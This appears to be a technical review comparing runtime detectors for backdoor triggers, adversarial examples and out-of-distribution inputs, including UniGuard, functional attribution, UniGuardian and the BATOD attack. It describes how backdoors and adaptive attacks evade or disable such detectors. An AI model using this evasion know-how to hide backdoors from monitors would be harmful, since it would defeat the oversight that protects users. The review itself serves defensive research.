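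### UniGuard's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues also attacked UniGuard themselves. They trained a backdoored model with a penalty that pulls the summary $z$ of each triggered image towards that of its clean original, and gave the attacker the defender's exact encoder. With the false-positive rate preset at 5%, UniGuard detected 89% of triggered images and flagged 8.3% of clean ones, compared with 99.6% and 4.7% for the ordinary version of the same backdoor. When the attacker had to train a separate encoder, UniGuard detected 91% of triggered images and flagged 7.9% of clean ones.

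These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the attack seems to have failed to give triggered images practically the same $z$ as their clean originals. The last two steps of UniGuard receive only $z$, so if the attack had succeeded, the detector would have to treat both images alike and could not flag 89% of one group and 8% of the other. Perhaps the penalty didn't carry over to new images, or perhaps the summaries of clean images also differ from one another by tiny amounts. Either way, a stronger attack is probably possible.

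The adaptive test with adversarial examples raises a similar doubt. UniGuard caught 87% of them and flagged 7.6% of clean images. But this attack changes neither the model nor the detector, so the rate for clean images should have stayed near 5%, and Fu and colleagues don't explain why it rose. The attack also produced working adversarial examples only 16% of the time, compared with 85% when it ignored the detector. The drop could mean that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak, and many defences have looked strong because the attacks used to test them were weak.

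Published evidence supports using UniGuard for two of the three purposes, detecting backdoor triggers and detecting adversarial examples. The UniGuard paper reports no tests on OOD inputs, and every clean image in its main tests came from the same dataset as the network's training images. Since UniGuard's last step accepts only inputs that resemble its clean sample, it would probably flag many photographs of cows and might also flag most snowy stop signs, but nobody has measured either.

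### Functional attribution shakes the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) take up ARC's idea of flagging outputs with an unusual cause in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They measure how well a set of trusted samples can explain the model's behaviour on a new input, without looking at activations. To do this, they change the weights slightly and observe which inputs the changes affect together.

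Suppose the sign classifier recognises speed limits by their digits. Damaging the weights it uses for this will lower its confidence on all real speed-limit signs at once. If it classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of a yellow square, that answer depends on other weights, so its confidence should rise and fall at different times from its confidence on real speed-limit signs.

The method generates about 2,000 altered copies of the model by a random walk through nearby weights. Each step fits the weights to some clean data, adds noise and pulls the weights back towards their original values. For each copy $w$, the method records the loss $\ell$, a measure of error, on every trusted sample $z_i$ and on the new input $x$. The defender doesn't know the correct label for $x$, so the model's original answer $\hat{y}$ takes its place. The score is

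$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \mathrm{Agg}_{z_i \in D_T}\; \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big),$$

where $D_T$ is the trusted set and a low score is suspicious. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the correlations, either by averaging them all or by averaging within each class and taking the highest result.

For example, suppose a trusted speed-limit sign has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on four copies of the model. If a new sign has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, their correlation with the trusted sign's losses is 1. If a marked stop sign has losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.

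Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Changing a model's weights in some directions quickly damages performance on clean data, while changing them in others has little effect. A backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact has to rely mainly on the second kind of direction. To a first approximation, two losses that depend on separate directions are uncorrelated. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. However, this reasoning depends on the attacker having hidden the backdoor without harming clean accuracy. Adversarial examples exploit the weights of a model that nobody has tampered with, so the reasoning doesn't obviously apply to them.

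### What the method can do one input at a time

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. It rates a defence by

$$\mathrm{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1\big),$$

counting a rejected clean image as an error. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, if the attack always worked before. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best single-input version of functional attribution averaged 0.93. STRIP was next with 0.83.

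A detector rated 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. It could get that rating by stopping an attack that otherwise always works while lowering clean accuracy by 14 points. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also gave each runtime detector the threshold that maximised its rating, which a defender without triggered inputs couldn't find. This treats the detectors equally but inflates all their ratings. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the lead over the next-best detector shrank to 0.63 against 0.59.

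The experiment closest to testing a single detector used one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave it clean images, triggered images, adversarial examples, and photos of house numbers as OOD inputs. They mapped the inputs so that those whose losses rise and fall together lie close together. The house numbers formed groups far from everything else. Adversarial examples formed separate groups beside the clean images, and triggered images separated from clean images of the attacker's target class.

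This is encouraging, but the evidence is a visualization, with no detection rates. The researchers also excluded adversarial examples aimed at the backdoor's target class, in case the perturbations came to resemble the trigger. Those examples would probably be the hardest to tell apart from inputs containing the trigger.

The map also compares all the test inputs with one another. A runtime detector has only the trusted set and the input in front of it, and the results for that situation are less complete:

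| Test | One input at a time | Whole batch together |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images, average rating on BackdoorBench | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial examples, clean CIFAR-10 model, AUROC | Not reported | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| OOD images similar to CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| OOD images very unlike CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| All kinds of input in one model | Not reported | Separate groups, no rates |

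Checking inputs in batches helps detect backdoor triggers because triggered inputs share a mechanism and so resemble one another. But systems that must act on each input immediately, such as a self-driving car deciding whether to brake, can't wait to collect a batch.

For OOD images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues changed the settings and measured how far the model's whole list of class probabilities moved, instead of the loss on its chosen answer. Like the Mahalanobis score in 2018, their method is therefore one idea with different parameters for each job. The single-input version did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score, which reached 0.880 and 0.907 and takes almost no computation.

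Functional attribution is also slow. On a fast graphics processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. Using 250 copies of the model instead of 2,000 would cut the time to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. On language models, it took 12 seconds per prompt with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds with 8 billion. These times are for many inputs processed together, which spreads the time spent generating the copies across them.

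Functional attribution achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested, including one trained against a Mahalanobis detector to hide from detectors based on activations. But nobody has yet trained a backdoor to make the losses on triggered and trusted inputs rise and fall together, so functional attribution has not faced an adaptive attack.

### A single score for prompts

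Language models have a detector with a similar name and a simpler test. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, group backdoor triggers, adversarial changes to a prompt and prompt injections together, because in each case a few added words steer the model. Their detector makes many copies of the prompt and masks a few words in each. For copy $i$, it measures the shift $S_i$ in the model's scores for the words of its original answer. The prompt's suspicion score is the largest standardised shift,

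$$\max_i \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}.$$

If one word is responsible for the answer, masking it should cause a much larger shift than masking other words. This test avoids the problem that triggers can be unusually stable, because it looks for the part of the input that the answer depends on.

The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 for backdoor triggers, 0.75 and 0.90 for prompt injections, and 0.75 and 0.81 for adversarial examples. The same score therefore tends to rank all three above clean prompts, but no single threshold would serve them equally well. The adversarial examples were unusual in that many consisted of a film review with a contradictory tag, such as a favourable review followed by "#Disappointed". A person might also hesitate over these, so it is debatable whether the model was wrong. Lin and colleagues counted only successful attacks and did not test OOD prompts. They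 acknowledge that rewriting a whole prompt weakens the signal, because no small group of words is then responsible.

### Three detectors in parallel

The obvious alternative is to run one specialised detector for each kind of input and raise an alarm if any of them does. If each has a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

$$1 - 0.99^3 \approx 2.97\%.$$

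The combined false alarm rate is 1% if the detectors all raise false alarms on the same inputs, and at most 3% otherwise. To guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%, the defender can limit each detector to about 0.33%.

Sharing a false-positive allowance lowers the catch rate of specialised detectors, and the loss is small for good detectors but large for mediocre ones. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and triggered scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 4. Tightening the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.33% lowers the catch rate from 95% to 90%. If the shift is only 3, the catch rate falls from 75% to 61%.

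Adding the three scores together would avoid splitting the allowance, but the scores can cancel out. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) describes an input that raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, leaving the sum unchanged. Tests for fragility and stability could easily behave this way, because a triggered input may look less fragile and more stable than a clean one.

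Magesh and colleagues instead convert each score into a p-value, using $n$ clean inputs that the defender has set aside:

$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean inputs with at least as high a score}}{1 + n}.$$

They then flag an input if enough of its p-values are small enough. Their rule keeps the total false-positive rate below a chosen limit with high probability, however the scores depend on one another. With three detectors and a limit of 1%, it flags an input if at least one p-value is at most 0.18%, at least two are at most 0.36% or all three are at most 0.55%. A further safety factor lowers these thresholds. Giving each detector a fixed threshold of 0.33% is simpler and catches more when only one detector responds to an attack, which is to be expected if the detectors are specialised.

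The experiments support combining scores, at least for OOD images. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score detected between 83% and 91% of images from four outside sources, at a false-positive rate of 10%. A combination of eleven scores detected 97% to 98%. The layers useful for detecting house numbers were mostly different from those useful for the other three sources, so no single score did well on all four. However, a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for most deployed systems, and the experiments included no attacks.

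A low threshold also requires more clean data. With $n$ clean inputs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector with a threshold of 0.33% needs at least 299 of them before it can raise any alarm. UniGuard had a related problem when it was trained on only 100 clean images, as its false-positive rate rose from the preset 1% to 4%. However, no amount of clean data covers harmless inputs from a different distribution. If all the clean images show dry weather, Magesh and colleagues' guarantee does not cover snowy ones.

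Running several detectors also takes time. *SpecGuard* notes that even a strong detector is hard to deploy if it adds another pass through a language model to every query. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector with a sensitive threshold, then running their own method on whatever it flags. If the fast detector flags 10% of clean images and their method confirms a tenth of those, the total false-positive rate is 1% and the average extra delay is about 12 milliseconds per image. But an attacker then has to fool only one of the two detectors. If the two detectors independently catch 99% and 95% of triggered inputs, together they catch 94%.

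### One alarm and three responses

Even a perfect combined detector would leave the operator with a decision, because the right response depends on the cause:

| Cause of the alarm | Response | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OOD input | Fall back on a safe action or ask a person | A short interruption, but an attack may go unnoticed |
| Adversarial example | Block the input and look for its source | A lost input, while any backdoor stays in place |
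| Triggered input | Withdraw the model and investigate its supplier or training data | The whole service stops for no reason |

Karunanayake and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that has to alert the driver and hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar scene. The car can keep using the same model afterwards, as it can after blocking an adversarial example. Blocking the input is not enough when it contains a backdoor trigger, because runtime monitoring flags a backdoor without removing it, as *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out. If the operator only discards the image of a marked stop sign, the next marked sign will activate the same backdoor.

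One detector could be enough at first, though, because all three causes call for much the same immediate response, which is not to act on the model's answer. The operator needs the diagnosis later, when there is time for slower tests. One test is to run the flagged input through an independently trained model. The yellow square should have little effect on that model, whereas the model would have no correct answer for the cow either. This test can't conclusively identify a backdoor trigger, because an adversarial example made for one model often fails on another too. Checking whether the original model's answer stays the same when the input is heavily disturbed could help separate triggers from adversarial examples, though stability is not a reliable guide to either.

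A single alarm is weak evidence of a backdoor. If only ten in a million images contain a trigger, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million images, so it would make no sense to withdraw the model after each one. The operator should look for groups of alarms that have something in common, because one trigger usually has to work on many inputs. Functional attribution in batches seems well suited to this, and at 0.12 seconds per image it could process 10,000 flagged images in about 20 minutes.

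Attackers could also exploit an operator who responds differently to each kind of alarm. If the operator withdraws a model whenever a flagged input appears to contain a trigger, an attacker could get a sound model withdrawn by submitting adversarial examples that imitate triggered inputs. The operator should therefore want stronger evidence, such as a reconstructed trigger that works on many clean images, before withdrawing a model.

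### A backdoor aimed at the OOD detector

Relying on one detector also creates a single point of failure, which a backdoor attacker can prepare to exploit. *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* (Taghavi and Mirzaei, 2024) presents BATOD, a backdoor that targets the OOD detector. One set of triggers makes the detector accept out-of-distribution images as in-distribution, and another makes it flag in-distribution images as OOD, mostly without changing their predicted class. A self-driving car with such a backdoor might accept a picture of a cow with a trigger on it as a road sign, or hand control to the driver at an ordinary stop sign with a trigger on it.

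By only poisoning data, the attacker reduced the OOD detector's AUROC on street scenes from 0.84 without triggers to 0.02 with them. With triggers present, the detector almost always ranked out-of-distribution images as more normal than in-distribution ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.07. Ordinary backdoors did much less damage, leaving the AUROC on street scenes between 0.44 and 0.60, because they move inputs between known classes rather than between known and unknown. Seven defences meant to remove or suppress backdoors did not restore the detector, and the AUROC with triggers stayed below 0.17 on every dataset.

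The attack poisoned about a tenth of the training set, far more than many backdoors need. Its lowest AUROC figures also come from settings where the attacker can mark both foreign and familiar images. For an attacker who marks only foreign ones, Taghavi and Mirzaei report 0.20 in one comparison and 0.03 in another without explaining the difference, though either would still be a serious failure for the detector.

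More detectors would help only if they measured different things. Taghavi and Mirzaei tried four OOD scores on the street scenes: the classifier's confidence, ODIN, the distance to the nearest neighbours in feature space and a statistical model of the activations. With triggers present, none had an AUROC above 0.08. All four depend on the same backdoored network, so one attack disabled them all. Three specialised detectors that used the same activations could fail in the same way.

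A defender could reduce this risk by basing one detector on a separate model from another source. Functional attribution may also fail in different cases from detectors that use activations, so its designers recommend using both. But it still relies on the backdoored model's outputs, and its designers have not yet measured how much the failures overlap.

### The missing benchmark

No published test answers the question directly. Each of the closest attempts leaves out something that a deployed detector would face:

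| | UniGuard | Functional attribution | UniGuardian | Combined OOD scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes | In batches only | Yes | No |
| Triggered inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OOD inputs | No | With a different score | No | Yes |
| Clean and backdoored models | Yes | In separate tests | In separate tests | Clean only |
| False-positive rate fixed in advance | Yes | No | No | Yes, at 10% |
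| Attack designed against the detector | By its designers | No | Rewritten prompts only | No |

A suitable benchmark would test each detector on a mix of clean and backdoored models, without labels to show which are backdoored. The detector would use one threshold per model, with a total false-positive rate of 1%. The test inputs would include backdoor triggers, adversarial examples, out-of-distribution inputs, and unusual but harmless inputs, and the benchmark would report results separately for each group.

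Adaptive attackers would then try to evade the detector, and at least one should aim a backdoor at the detector itself, as BATOD does. The benchmark should run the same test on three specialised detectors that together are allowed as many false alarms and as much computing time as the single detector. If the single detector caught as many inputs of every kind as the three did, and resisted attacks as well, it would be the better choice for the first alarm. Operators would still need to identify the cause of the alarm, so the benchmark should also measure how often each system identifies it correctly.
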